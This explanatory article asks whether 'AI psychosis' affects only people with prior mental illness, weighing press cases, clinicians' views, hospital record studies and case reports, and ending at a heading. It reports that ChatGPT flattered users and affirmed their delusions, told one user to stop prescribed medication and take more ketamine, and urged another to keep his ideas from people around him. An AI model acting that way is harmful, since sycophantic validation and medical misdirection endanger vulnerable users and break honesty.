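# Does “AI psychosis” only affect people with prior mental illness?

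## The 2025 reports and what the claim says

"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a diagnosis, for delusions or psychosis that begin or worsen while a person is using a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The label spread in the spring and summer of 2025, when journalists described users who came to believe, over weeks of conversation, that they had discovered new mathematics, that they lived in a simulation, or that the software was alive. According to several of these reports, the person had no history of mental illness. A common reply was that chatbots only do this to people who were already ill or close to it. Clinicians have mostly made a more careful claim, which is easy to confuse with this one because "already ill" can mean several things.

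### Psychosis, delusion and mania

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It is a symptom that can have many causes. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist who had treated heavy chatbot users, listed drugs, trauma, lack of sleep, fever and conditions like schizophrenia. Psychiatrists who suspect psychosis look for delusions, disorganised thinking and hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there). A delusion is a false belief that persists despite contrary evidence. Mania is a period of abnormally elevated or irritable mood and high energy, and it can include delusions, often grandiose ones.

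*The Rise of "AI Psychosis"*, a review for clinicians by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, describes delusions as lying on a continuum of conviction. Someone who still half doubts the idea may give it up, but someone who is completely convinced may be impossible to persuade. Many of the 2025 cases fall somewhere on this continuum, which is one reason people disagree about what to call them.

The term is used loosely in other ways too. Columbia Magazine applies "AI psychosis" to cases in which chatbot use reportedly "caused, or intensified" psychiatric symptoms, although causing symptoms is very different from intensifying them. An NPR story, Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), reports that people use "AI delusions" and "spirals" for anything from an unhealthy attachment to a full break with reality. In the narrower sense,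 a delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot strengthen a false belief turn by turn, which does not necessarily amount to psychosis.

### How the story broke

An early account that drew wide attention was a Reddit thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis", by someone worried about their partner. According to Deccan Herald, the poster wrote that the chatbot was doing nothing special but answered as though it were addressing a superior being.

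Miles Klee, a culture writer at Rolling Stone, followed the thread with an article on 4 May 2025 about families who had lost someone to this kind of belief. The husband of one woman, whom Klee called Kat, first used a chatbot to compose messages to her, then began asking it philosophical questions, and eventually told her that he could save the universe. At their last meeting he made her switch off her phone because he feared spies. Kat's story, like the Reddit post, came from a partner. Neither her husband nor a doctor had described his psychiatric history.

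Klee later explained the choice of words in the KQED podcast episode *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*. A psychiatrist had pointed out that "psychosis" was not quite accurate because the reports described delusions, which can occur as part of psychosis. Klee added that the delusions were happening to people without a diagnosis of schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or anything related. The lack of a diagnosis does not rule out prior mental illness, since many people with a mental illness have never been diagnosed.

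The argument about prior illness is about as old as the story, since retellings of the Rolling Stone article already differed on it. Tangermann, in *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, wrote that OpenAI's technology might be driving "countless" users into psychosis. NDTV's *Experts Alarmed After Some ChatGPT Users Experience Bizarre Delusions* reported that, according to experts, the chatbot was exacerbating existing mental health issues.

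In The Verge's *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025), Kashmir Hill of The New York Times recounts that, from March 2025, strangers wrote to her announcing grand discoveries and saying ChatGPT had told them to contact her. She assumed at first that they were mentally unstable, but many seemed stable when she interviewed them. She concluded that this could happen to people without earlier mental health issues, "as far as I know". Her first article on these spirals, published on 13 June, opened with an accountant named Eugene Torres. Another, in August, was about a Canadian recruiter named Allan Brooks and, unlike the earlier stories, drew on the whole conversation with the chatbot.

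### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

The Times's August analysis drew on a transcript of more than 3,000 pages. The chat ran to over a million words and 300 hours, according to Fortune (2025). Brooks typed about 90,000 of those words, according to HRD's *AI psychosis prompts calls for workplace accommodations*, and ChatGPT wrote the rest, more than nine-tenths of the text.

*Man vs. Machine*, a Toronto Life article (Milton, 2026), follows the chat almost day by day. Brooks, a divorced father of three who had not finished high school, had used ChatGPT for years for emails and recipes, and for a time as a stand-in for therapy after his marriage broke up. On 6 May 2025 he watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, and that night he asked ChatGPT about it. He suggested that ordinary mathematics was a flat description of a world with more dimensions, and that numbers themselves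 might change over time. Within 36 messages, ChatGPT replied that he had "pierced the veil".

Brooks asked the chatbot whether he sounded delusional, and it answered, "Not even remotely crazy." When he objected that he had little education, it brought up Leonardo da Vinci. He kept checking in this way for three weeks, and Jutla and colleagues put the number of reassurances at over fifty. He also sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic, so the first outside opinions he got didn't discourage him either.

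Brooks's belief in the theory grew as ChatGPT suggested new uses for it. ChatGPT proposed trying it on the knapsack problem, a classic puzzle about packing the most valuable load into a limited space, and walked Brooks through code that he did not understand. It then declared that they had broken modern encryption, and by 15 May Brooks was writing to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police to warn them. Two days later it called surveillance by a security agency "probable", and he began checking the street through his curtains. By then he was spending more than ten hours a day in the chat, eating little and sleeping badly. His brother thought he was in "some sort of mania with delusions of grandeur". Futurism recounts that when Brooks mistyped the theory's name, "chronoarithmics", with an m, ChatGPT adopted the new spelling.

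Brooks tested the theory twice on Gemini, Google's chatbot. The first time, he asked leading questions, and Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, he would be a genius on an almost unprecedented level. On 24 May, after dozens of experts had ignored his messages, he asked again neutrally, as a hypothetical. Gemini rated the chance that such a discovery was real as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour, Brooks relayed each chatbot's replies to the other. ChatGPT first defended the theory, then conceded that none of it was real.

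Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran the company's safety tools over one stretch of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT unwaveringly agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of them and flattered him by calling him unique in 91 per cent, a pattern researchers call sycophancy.

Whether this was psychosis is unclear. Neither Michigan Public nor Milton reports a diagnosis, and a belief that collapses after half an hour of contrary argument doesn't fit the definition of a delusion well. But he had held on to it despite his brother's doubts, his own, and days of silence from the people he wrote to, and it led him to scan the school drop-off line for agents. On the scale that Jutla and colleagues describe, he seems to have been strongly but not completely convinced.

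The evidence that Brooks had no mental health issues before the episode is mainly his own word. Michigan Public writes that he "said he had" none, while Fortune and Jutla and colleagues omit the attribution and state it as fact. He may well be right. Accounts of Torres's case omit more than an attribution.

### Eugene Torres and the lost qualifier

Torres, who was 42, had used ChatGPT for office tasks before he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that reality is an artificial world under someone else's control. According to the summary in *Spiraling with ChatGPT* (Ha, 2025), ChatGPT seemed to confirm the theory and told Torres that he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from within. For a week he believed that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape by unplugging his mind from it. He told the chatbot which drugs he was taking, and it instructed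 him to stop his sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine (an anaesthetic that can make people feel detached from their surroundings), and keep "minimal interaction" with other people. He followed all of these instructions. He also asked whether he could fly if he truly believed that he could.

The Times, citing Torres and his mother, reported that he had "no history of mental illness that might cause breaks with reality". That description excludes illnesses such as schizophrenia, but not an anxiety disorder, insomnia or depression.

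Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, quoted the passage on the day it appeared and objected to its whole framing. He did not think a man on sleeping pills, anti-anxiety medication and ketamine sounded "completely stable", and he noted that Torres had brought up the simulation himself. Gruber granted that ChatGPT had answered badly, but he saw no evidence that it had caused the delusions and concluded that it had fed those of "an already unwell person". That inference is hasty, because doctors prescribe sleeping pills and anti-anxiety drugs to many people who never lose touch with reality, and the passage gives no reason for Torres's use of any of the three drugs. Still, Gruber and the Times hardly contradict each other on Torres's history, since Gruber pointed to signs of a different kind of illness from the one the Times denied.

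Later accounts dropped that distinction. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* says Torres "had no prior history of mental illness", without the limiting clause or the source, although it also mentions that the chatbot suggested altering his medications. By November, the shorter version had become a standard description of such cases. When seven lawsuits, with Brooks among the plaintiffs, accused OpenAI of driving users to suicide or harmful delusions, a second article in Fortune (2025) summarized the claim as applying "even when they had no prior mental health issues".

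The shortened version claims much more than the Times did. It also makes the anti-anxiety medication seem to refute the story, although the medication doesn't contradict the Times's original sentence.

### Four versions of the claim

The reply that chatbots only affect the already ill has the same looseness. It can mean that "AI psychosis" happens only to people with:

- (a) prior psychosis, meaning an earlier psychotic episode or a psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia;
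- (b) any prior mental illness, including depression, anxiety or ADHD;
- (c) an identifiable vulnerability, meaning something that raises the risk of psychosis and that a careful doctor could find, such as psychosis in the family, sleep loss, drug use or severe stress;
- (d) some vulnerability, known or hidden.

Torres's case shows how much these differ. If he and his mother are right, he is a counterexample to (a). Whether he is a counterexample to (b) depends on why he was taking the medication. He fits (c), since he was using ketamine before the spiral began, and he fits (d), as anyone would.

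Because of the word "only", one solid counterexample is enough to refute any of the first three. Evidence that most affected people had been ill before would be important, but it would support a claim with "mostly" in place of "only". The record of a counterexample must also give some reason to think that the conversations contributed, because so many people use chatbots that some will become psychotic during heavy use by coincidence.

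Version (a) is the easiest to test. It is false if one person has a first psychotic episode to which a chatbot contributed, even if that person has had depression for years. Doctors would have to confirm the psychosis and rule out an earlier, unnoticed episode.

Refuting (b) requires showing that the person had no psychiatric disorder at all, which is harder. An empty medical file proves only that nobody made a diagnosis. A thorough psychiatric interview, old records and relatives' memories would together be decent evidence. A newspaper's "no history of mental illness" is much weaker evidence, even when it is true.

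The list in (c) is a problem because nearly every adult has slept badly or been under stress at some point in the past year. A fair test has to fix beforehand which factors count and how severe they must be. When the factors appeared also matters. Brooks lost sleep, and in Milton's account he began smoking cannabis compulsively near the end, but he was obsessed with the theory within 48 hours of the first question about pi. A defender of (c) could still count the sleep loss, but then the chat would have partly caused the vulnerability, and the claim would no longer be about what sort of person Brooks was before it.

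Version (d) differs in kind because almost nothing could count against it. Jutla and colleagues come near it when they write that in the reported cases "potentially an existing vulnerability – unrecognized, unreported, or both – was present". Their caution is sensible, since press reports cannot show that a chatbot alone made a healthy person psychotic. Version (d) drops "potentially" and adds "only". If doctors examine someone after an episode and find no illness, no family history, no drugs and no unusual stress, a defender of (d) can still answer that the vulnerability was hidden. The only proof offered is the episode itself, so "vulnerable" comes to mean little more than "a person to whom this happened".

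To find evidence against (d), researchers would need to measure people's vulnerability before anyone fell ill. If people who scored low became psychotic with heavy chatbot use as often as people who scored high, the claim would be less plausible, though its defender could still say that the measure had missed something. The same reasoning applies to every other cause of psychosis, since anyone who becomes psychotic after a week without sleep was, in this sense, vulnerable to losing sleep. Claim (d) also leaves open whether the chatbot was an amplifier, worsening symptoms that were already present, or a catalyst, setting off new ones in a person who had been well. It would still be true if somebody carried a hidden vulnerability for forty years without trouble, became deluded after three weeks of talking to a chatbot, and would never have fallen ill otherwise.

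## The view that chatbots only amplify an existing vulnerability

Keith Sakata, the psychiatrist who listed the causes of psychosis for The Philadelphia Inquirer, gave this view its best-known form when he wrote, "AI is the trigger, but not the gun." In August 2025 he wrote on X that he had seen a dozen people hospitalized after "losing touch with reality because of AI". According to Harrison Dupré, in *Research Psychiatrist Warns He’s Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*, he then qualified this by saying that chatbots tended to be one factor among several, along with sleep loss, drugs and mood episodes, and that a link between a chatbot and a breakdown did not prove that one had caused the other.

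He was blunter in an interview for Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*: "A.I. isn’t causing psychosis. People come in with vulnerabilities." He thought chatbots sped up the illness and made it more severe, and he called the result "A.I.-aided psychosis". Many of the 12 patients had risk factors such as mental illness, substance use, pregnancy or an infection, and the group was a small fraction of the people he treats.

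Sakata did not say "only" in either place. His list of risk factors also extends well beyond prior mental illness, so a case involving a pregnant woman with no psychiatric history would fit version (c) of the claim but refute version (b). He also wrote in the thread that "we're all vulnerable", which seems to conflict with the idea that chatbots endanger only one kind of person.

### How far other clinicians go

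In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, calls it "very rare" for a chatbot to set off psychosis in someone with no history of it. After reading the news in 2025, he expected a wave of patients, but none came. He also warns that press reports may leave out details such as a family history of schizophrenia. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist interviewed for UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but adds that "we don't know for sure".

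Ragy Girgis of Columbia University comes closest to saying that chatbots only amplify an existing vulnerability. The interviewer for the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* asked him whether a person would need an existing disorder, a predisposition, or an already heightened conviction about something to be affected. He answered, "Generally, yes." That allows exceptions, and the third condition is very easy to meet, since Girgis himself says that most people, perhaps all, are partly convinced of some unusual idea.

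Other clinicians have reported patients who don't fit the pattern. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) summarises a January 2026 *New York Times* report on the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. In one year, a forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges, and chatbot use had intensified delusional thinking in two of them before the crime. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center saw seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, and some of them had no history of mental illness. We can't estimate from these anecdotes what share of patients had been well before, but they show that clinicians are not unanimous.

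The stronger claim came from outside medicine. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", dismissed the whole concept on a podcast released on 15 August 2025. Gizmodo's *All-In Podcast Boys Poke Fun at Uber Founder’s ‘AI Psychosis’* quotes him comparing it to the "moral panic" over social media. He then cited a psychiatrist who doubted that chatbots could induce psychosis without other social and genetic risk factors. "In other words," Sacks concluded, "this is just a manifestation or outlet for pre-existing problems." That conclusion doesn't follow, because a chatbot that does harm only in combination with other risk factors is still one of the causes, not merely an outlet. *White House AI czar David Sacks says 'AI psychosis' is similar to...* (2025), which reports Sacks's remark, also mentions a psychiatrist who said some patients had been using the technology before they had any mental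 health issues.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, took the opposite view. Futurism reports that he fears people with no particular risk of mental illness are having breakdowns too. Neither man is a clinician, and Suleyman's fear is not evidence that this is happening.

### The dispute over the label

People who doubt the reports often point out, correctly, that "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis. Robert Hart interviewed more than a dozen psychiatrists and researchers for a September 2025 WIRED article, "AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All". One of them, James MacCabe of King's College London, called "psychosis" a misnomer and suggested "AI delusional disorder" instead, according to a mailing-list post, *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*.

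*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for and against a new diagnosis. The reported cases mostly involve delusions, rarely hallucinations, and seldom the disorganised thinking common in schizophrenia. Some may already fit an existing diagnosis, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, a brief psychosis that comes on quickly. The popular label also implies an unproven cause. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary, likewise calls the phenomenon a new presentation of "familiar psychopathology". In favour of a diagnosis, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that it would prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbots and give researchers shared criteria for counting cases. They also think the phenomenon is new in that a chatbot, unlike the radios and televisions people have long had delusions about, replies to the user, and its replies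 can add to the delusion.

None of this settles who is affected. If a woman with no psychiatric history becomes psychotic after weeks of talking to a chatbot, and the conversations contributed, she is a counterexample to the claim whether her doctor records "AI psychosis" or "acute and transient psychotic disorder". Au Yeung and colleagues list onset in people without prior mental health history as an open question, separate from whether the condition deserves its own name.

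The loose label makes cases harder to count. Torous complains that people apply it whenever AI is involved at all. Including everyone with schizophrenia whose delusions feature AI will make prior illness look more common than it is among people whom chatbots have harmed, while including people who have merely fallen in love with a chatbot could make it look less common.

### Vulnerability and stress

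The argument from vulnerability has a better scientific basis. In the stress-vulnerability model, which Zubin and Spring proposed in 1977, psychosis develops when stress exceeds what a person can adapt to, and more vulnerable people reach that point sooner. Hudon and Stip apply the model to chatbots in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*. The vulnerabilities they list include genes, early trauma and certain habits of thought. In this model, the chatbot is a new source of stress. It is available at all hours, and it can make users lose sleep and replace friends who might have disagreed with them.

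Girgis puts the risk of schizophrenia at about 1 per cent in the general population, 9 per cent for the child of a parent who has it, and around 45 per cent for the twin of someone who has it. So a man who has never been ill but whose mother had schizophrenia has about nine times the usual risk. The best reason to distrust "no prior history" in a newspaper is that this man could truthfully tell a reporter he has no history of mental illness, and the reporter might never learn about his mother.

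By the same figures, more than half of those twins never develop schizophrenia, so vulnerability is not the whole explanation. Something else must make a difference, and it can equally be called a cause. Sakata compared chatbots to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer but do not give it to every smoker. We still say that smoking causes cancer, even though smokers surely differ in how susceptible they are.

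Whether a chatbot caused someone's illness therefore depends on whether they would have become ill at about the same time without it. Two of Torous's examples show that this is separate from whether they had been ill before. In one, a person who is developing schizophrenia comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The schizophrenia would probably go on developing without the chatbot. In the other, a person has been managing a diagnosed mental illness well until an imaginary romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night, and they start to withdraw from other people. This person has a prior illness, but the chatbot seems to have caused the decline.

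The model treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so a fairly robust person could still become psychotic under enough stress. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists disturbed sleep and social withdrawal among the risk factors that chatbot use may itself increase. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) suggest that when previously healthy people become deluded, the relevant weaknesses may resemble those that draw people into conspiracy theories or cults, such as confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). Nearly everyone has some confirmation bias, so a defender who counts it as a vulnerability has moved to version (d), which almost nothing could refute.

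### How much could be coincidence

Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so some people will have a first psychotic episode while using one heavily, even if chatbots are harmless. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If they resembled the general population, about 8 million would develop schizophrenia at some point in their lives, based on Girgis's figure of 1 per cent. Spread evenly over fifty years, that is roughly 160,000 new cases a year, or 20 for every 100,000 users, not counting other psychotic disorders. Girgis put the number of reported cases of "AI psychosis" in the double digits.

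Sarma adds a reason to expect heavy chatbot use just before a breakdown, even if the chatbot doesn't cause it. For one of his patients, who has bipolar disorder, taking a lot of showers is an early sign of a manic episode, not a cause of it. People who are becoming psychotic may similarly turn to chatbots to talk about their new beliefs.

A survey by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, gives some idea of the proportions. He asked readers of his blog, without telling them the topic beforehand, whether anyone close to them had shown signs of "AI psychosis". The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. Assuming that each respondent had about 150 people in mind, he arrived at roughly one case per 10,000 people a year. (The same method gave about the right share of people named Michael.) He could classify 60 of the cases:

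| What respondents reported | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic or bipolar disorder before the chatbot | 19 |
| Other major risk factors, such as drug use, PTSD or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factors, and odd beliefs short of psychosis | 16 |
| No known risk factors, and apparently full psychosis | 6 |

These are friends' and relatives' impressions, and a friend may not know about a psychotic episode ten years ago. Taken at face value, they suggest that most cases, but not all, involve an existing vulnerability. But Alexander's estimate for the last group is only about 1 in 100,000 people a year, and on the rough estimate above, 20 in 100,000 would develop schizophrenia anyway. If one in twenty of those people happened to be absorbed in a chatbot at the time, coincidence would explain the whole group.

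OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a much larger number. It estimates that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency, which Au Yeung and colleagues convert to roughly 560,000 of 800 million people. The figure does not show how many of them had been ill before, or whether ChatGPT had anything to do with their symptoms. Messages from users who already had schizophrenia would count too. Many of the 560,000 may not be ill at all, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false alarms.

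The coincidence argument is a strong objection to treating anecdotes, or OpenAI's percentage, as proof that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. But it doesn't establish that chatbots only amplify an existing vulnerability, because chance would produce some cases without necessarily producing all of them. Researchers would have to compare how often first psychotic episodes occur among heavy users and among similar people who rarely use chatbots, and they don't have that comparison. As Augustin and colleagues point out, nobody knows how many intensive users stay well, and no reported case has yet established that a chatbot caused the delusions.

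### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

Hospital records at least contain a doctor's description of the patient rather than a reporter's. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt, unlike those at Torous's hospital in Boston, had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, and so searched their records.

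*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) started with 215,712 people who had received mental health care in that setting. The researchers searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the matching notes by hand. That left 73 patients. The notes for 28 of them described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse, which the researchers classed as "AI psychosis". Another 17 had used chatbots harmlessly, for instance to find recipes. The last 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

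| | "AI psychosis" (28) | Harmless use (17) | Delusions about AI, no documented use (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic episode | 17 | 3 | 8 |
| History of psychiatric medication | 25 | 16 | 24 |
| History of outpatient treatment | 24 | 16 | 22 |
| Prior psychiatric hospitalisation | 16 | 14 | 22 |

The team also sorted the 28 cases by the chatbot's role, using a typology by Flathers, Roux and Torous. Besides catalyst and amplifier, the typology includes co-author, where the chatbot develops a harmful story with the user, and object, where the delusion is about the chatbot. The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in none. The remaining case fitted none of the four roles.

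The Vanderbilt researchers counted 18 cases in which the chatbot was an amplifier and three in which it was a catalyst. How strongly this supports the view that chatbots only worsen what is already there depends on what "already there" means. Torous describes the amplifier role as applying to patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, while the Vanderbilt researchers required only that symptoms had begun before the chatbot worsened them. Of their 28 patients, 17 were in a first psychotic episode and 18 were amplifier cases, so at least seven were both. Some of those patients may have been ill for only a short time before the chatbot worsened their symptoms. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages find their experiences confusing and are "hungry for answers", which a chatbot will readily supply.

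The 17 first episodes count against version (a), which limits "AI psychosis" to people with prior psychosis. Doctors had diagnosed a psychotic disorder in all 17 patients, and the raters judged from the notes that chatbot use had made it worse. "First episode" here means the first time a patient came to psychiatric care with psychotic symptoms, so one or two may have had an earlier, untreated episode. For version (a) to hold, each of the 17 must have had such an episode, or the raters must have been wrong about the chatbot's role in that patient's case.

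Version (b), which requires only some prior mental illness, fits these patients much better. Of the 28, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 24 of outpatient treatment. Even if all the exceptions were first-episode patients, at least 14 of those 17 had taken medication and at least 13 had been outpatients. Most of them seem to have needed help for something before they became psychotic. The three catalyst patients are possible counterexamples, because that category requires previous good health. But Bergson and colleagues do not report whether these were the same three who had no history of medication, and nobody has clinically validated the rating system.

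The treatment histories may also be less informative than they look, because Bergson and colleagues don't specify whether "history" includes care for the current episode. The same is unclear for hospital admissions. Sixteen patients had a prior psychiatric hospitalisation and 17 were in a first psychotic episode, so at least five were in both groups. Those patients may have been in hospital earlier for something else, such as severe depression, in which case they illustrate the difference between (a) and (b) well. Or the count may include admissions for the current episode. If the medication count also includes treatment for the current episode, the support for (b) is considerably weaker, because doctors give medication to most people who arrive with psychosis.

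Past treatment was also just as common among the 17 patients who had used chatbots harmlessly, 16 of whom had taken psychiatric medication. The high numbers therefore probably reflect who appears in psychiatric records more than whom chatbots affect. A person who became deluded and recovered at home without seeing a psychiatrist could not have been among the 28. The seven patients whom the Vanderbilt psychologist described to the Times may well be among the 28, so the two reports should not count as independent evidence.

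A Danish records study by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard is even less suited to testing the claim. It looked for harmful effects of chatbot use only among patients with mental illness in a large psychiatric service, so it could not show whether the same effects occur in people who have never been mentally ill. Au Yeung and colleagues cite the study as early evidence that chatbots may worsen eating disorders and other existing conditions.

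## The evidence from people with no known prior illness

Psychiatric records are a poor source of cases among people who had never needed psychiatric care. A report on a single patient can be more informative if the doctors took a full history and read the patient's chatbot conversations. Doctors in San Francisco and in Denmark have done both. The San Francisco patient had three psychiatric diagnoses but had never been psychotic, and the Danish patient had no psychiatric history.

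### A woman looking for her dead brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional with a history of major depression, generalised anxiety disorder and ADHD. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never had psychosis or mania. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and a grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but the doctors recorded no psychosis in the family.

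Ms. A knew from her studies and her job how language models work, though she had not worked with chatbots. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she started using GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. She asked it about mundane things, but also about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, and whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She stayed up another night doing this.

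The chat log shows that ChatGPT's replies began to go along with her as she pushed. She gave it details about her brother and told it to use "magical realism energy". Its replies included warnings that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was not possible. But they also included a long list of traces he had left online, and a claim that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging with which she could build an AI that sounded like him. As her conviction grew, the replies included reassurances that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her.

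Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions disappeared on the third, and she went home after seven days with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis". Her doctors had not yet ruled out bipolar disorder.

Three months later she relapsed. Her outpatient psychiatrist had taken her off the antipsychotic and restarted both earlier drugs, and she had gone back to ChatGPT, which she named Alfred. By then it ran on GPT-5, a newer model that she found "much harder to manipulate". After sleeping little because of air travel, she again believed she was in touch with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital.

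Pierre and colleagues write that the delusions in her relapse arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which supports the view that its role was "more coincidental than causal". Stopping an antipsychotic, restarting a stimulant and losing sleep could together explain the relapse. They can't fully explain the first episode in the same way, because she had already formed the belief about her brother before the relapse, and it only had to return.

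Joseph Pierre, the lead author, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the belief arose only during the night of immersive chatbot use: "There was no precursor." But Ms. A described a longstanding tendency to "magical thinking", and the phrase "supposed to find" was hers. She seems to have brought the first version of the idea to ChatGPT, which then made it more plausible and detailed. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped to form the delusions, rather than merely featuring in them, as a television might. Amandeep Jutla, whose review of such cases was mentioned earlier, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

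Ms. A's case is evidence against version (a) of the claim, that AI psychosis only affects people with prior psychosis. The 17 first-episode patients whom Bergson and colleagues found at Vanderbilt are also evidence against it, but in Ms. A's case readers can use the log to follow the belief as it grew. Her case is not evidence against version (b), that AI psychosis only affects people with some prior mental illness, because she had three diagnoses.

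Some retellings leave out her diagnoses. ICANotes' *AI Chatbot Psychosis and Digital Delusions*, a guide for clinicians, describes her as having "no prior psychiatric history" in the same sentence that mentions her prescription stimulant. A reader could make the same mistake from López González, *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, an article for the university's own psychiatry department. It correctly reports no history of psychosis and names sleep loss, the stimulant and magical thinking as risk factors, but it doesn't mention her depression or anxiety disorder. Live Science lists all three diagnoses, as does *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbot safety whose table of published cases puts them beside the words "no prior psychosis or mania".

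In a 2025 PBS interview, *What to know about ‘AI psychosis’ and the effect of AI chatbots*, Pierre said he had also seen "a few cases" of people who had no substantial mental health issues before they came to hospital. He gave no details, and he thought chatbots much more often worsened an existing problem.

### A Danish student and his diary

A Danish case report, a preprint from August 2026, gives the details that Pierre's remark lacks. The patient was a man in his twenties who was finishing a master's thesis and had friends, a girlfriend and a close family. He had never been depressed, manic or hypomanic (mildly manic), took no medication, and used no drugs apart from a little alcohol.

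He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks until, about three months before his admission in 2025, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. He found the answer uncannily accurate, and later told the Danish newspaper Weekendavisen, "It felt as though it knew me." He began writing to it much more, and over the next four weeks he and ChatGPT developed a story about a secret resistance movement called "the Herd", whose origins went back to the beginning of the universe. He believed that as a member he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from the tariffs the United States had just imposed. ChatGPT praised his ideas, linked them to news events and urged him not to share them with people who would not understand.

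About eight weeks before he was admitted, his family noticed during a trip that he was elated, talkative and sleeping less than usual. He saw a psychologist from time to time and seemed to improve a little, then got worse. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the national parliament until the security service asked him to leave. When he began contacting prominent politicians, his family took him to a psychiatric emergency department, where he compared himself to Churchill.

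He agreed to go into a closed ward but soon wanted to leave, threw water at a doctor, and was so agitated that staff detained him and injected a sedative against his will. He kept writing to ChatGPT from the ward, and it kept confirming his beliefs. On the fifth day he went home at his own request. The doctors thought he was no longer psychotic, but months later he admitted that he had still been psychotic and had known what to say to get out. He never took the antipsychotic they prescribed. Three weeks after discharge, an outpatient team found no delusions. After seven months he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

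The doctors had been unsure whether he had a brief psychotic disorder or a manic episode. He had told staff on arrival that some of his ideas came from ChatGPT, but nobody followed this up. About six months after discharge, he read an article in Weekendavisen about delusions and chatbots, which mentioned that the newspaper had found no Danish cases, and he contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the whole chat log only after that. The log made his grandiosity much clearer, and the final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

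His psychiatrist and a co-author present his illness as new. They describe Ms. A's as probably a worsening of existing illness, because she had depression and ADHD and had lacked sleep before both episodes. They also distinguish his case from that of the patient in Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine before he became manic.

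The contrast with Ms. A is fair, but "worsening" is an odd word for what happened to her. Depression and ADHD do not normally progress to a belief that one's dead brother has left behind a digital version of himself. "Worsening" would fit if she turns out to have bipolar disorder, which often begins with depression. Otherwise she developed a new illness in addition to her existing ones, and Pierre and colleagues' term, "new-onset psychosis", describes that better.

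The Danish man's clean history is unusually well supported. Pierre and colleagues warn that people whom the press describes as previously healthy may have had risk factors that nobody looked for, but this man's doctors looked for many of them. They interviewed him and his family, and a physical examination, blood tests and a heart tracing showed nothing wrong. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, although this is somewhat at odds with the family's memory of the trip. However, the blood tests listed did not include a drug test, so the only evidence that he took no drugs is what he and his family reported. The report also says several times that he had no family history of mental illness, but its most detailed passage on his background rules out only "serious" mental illness in the family, a narrower claim much like the one about Eugene Torres.

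### Did ChatGPT cause the mania?

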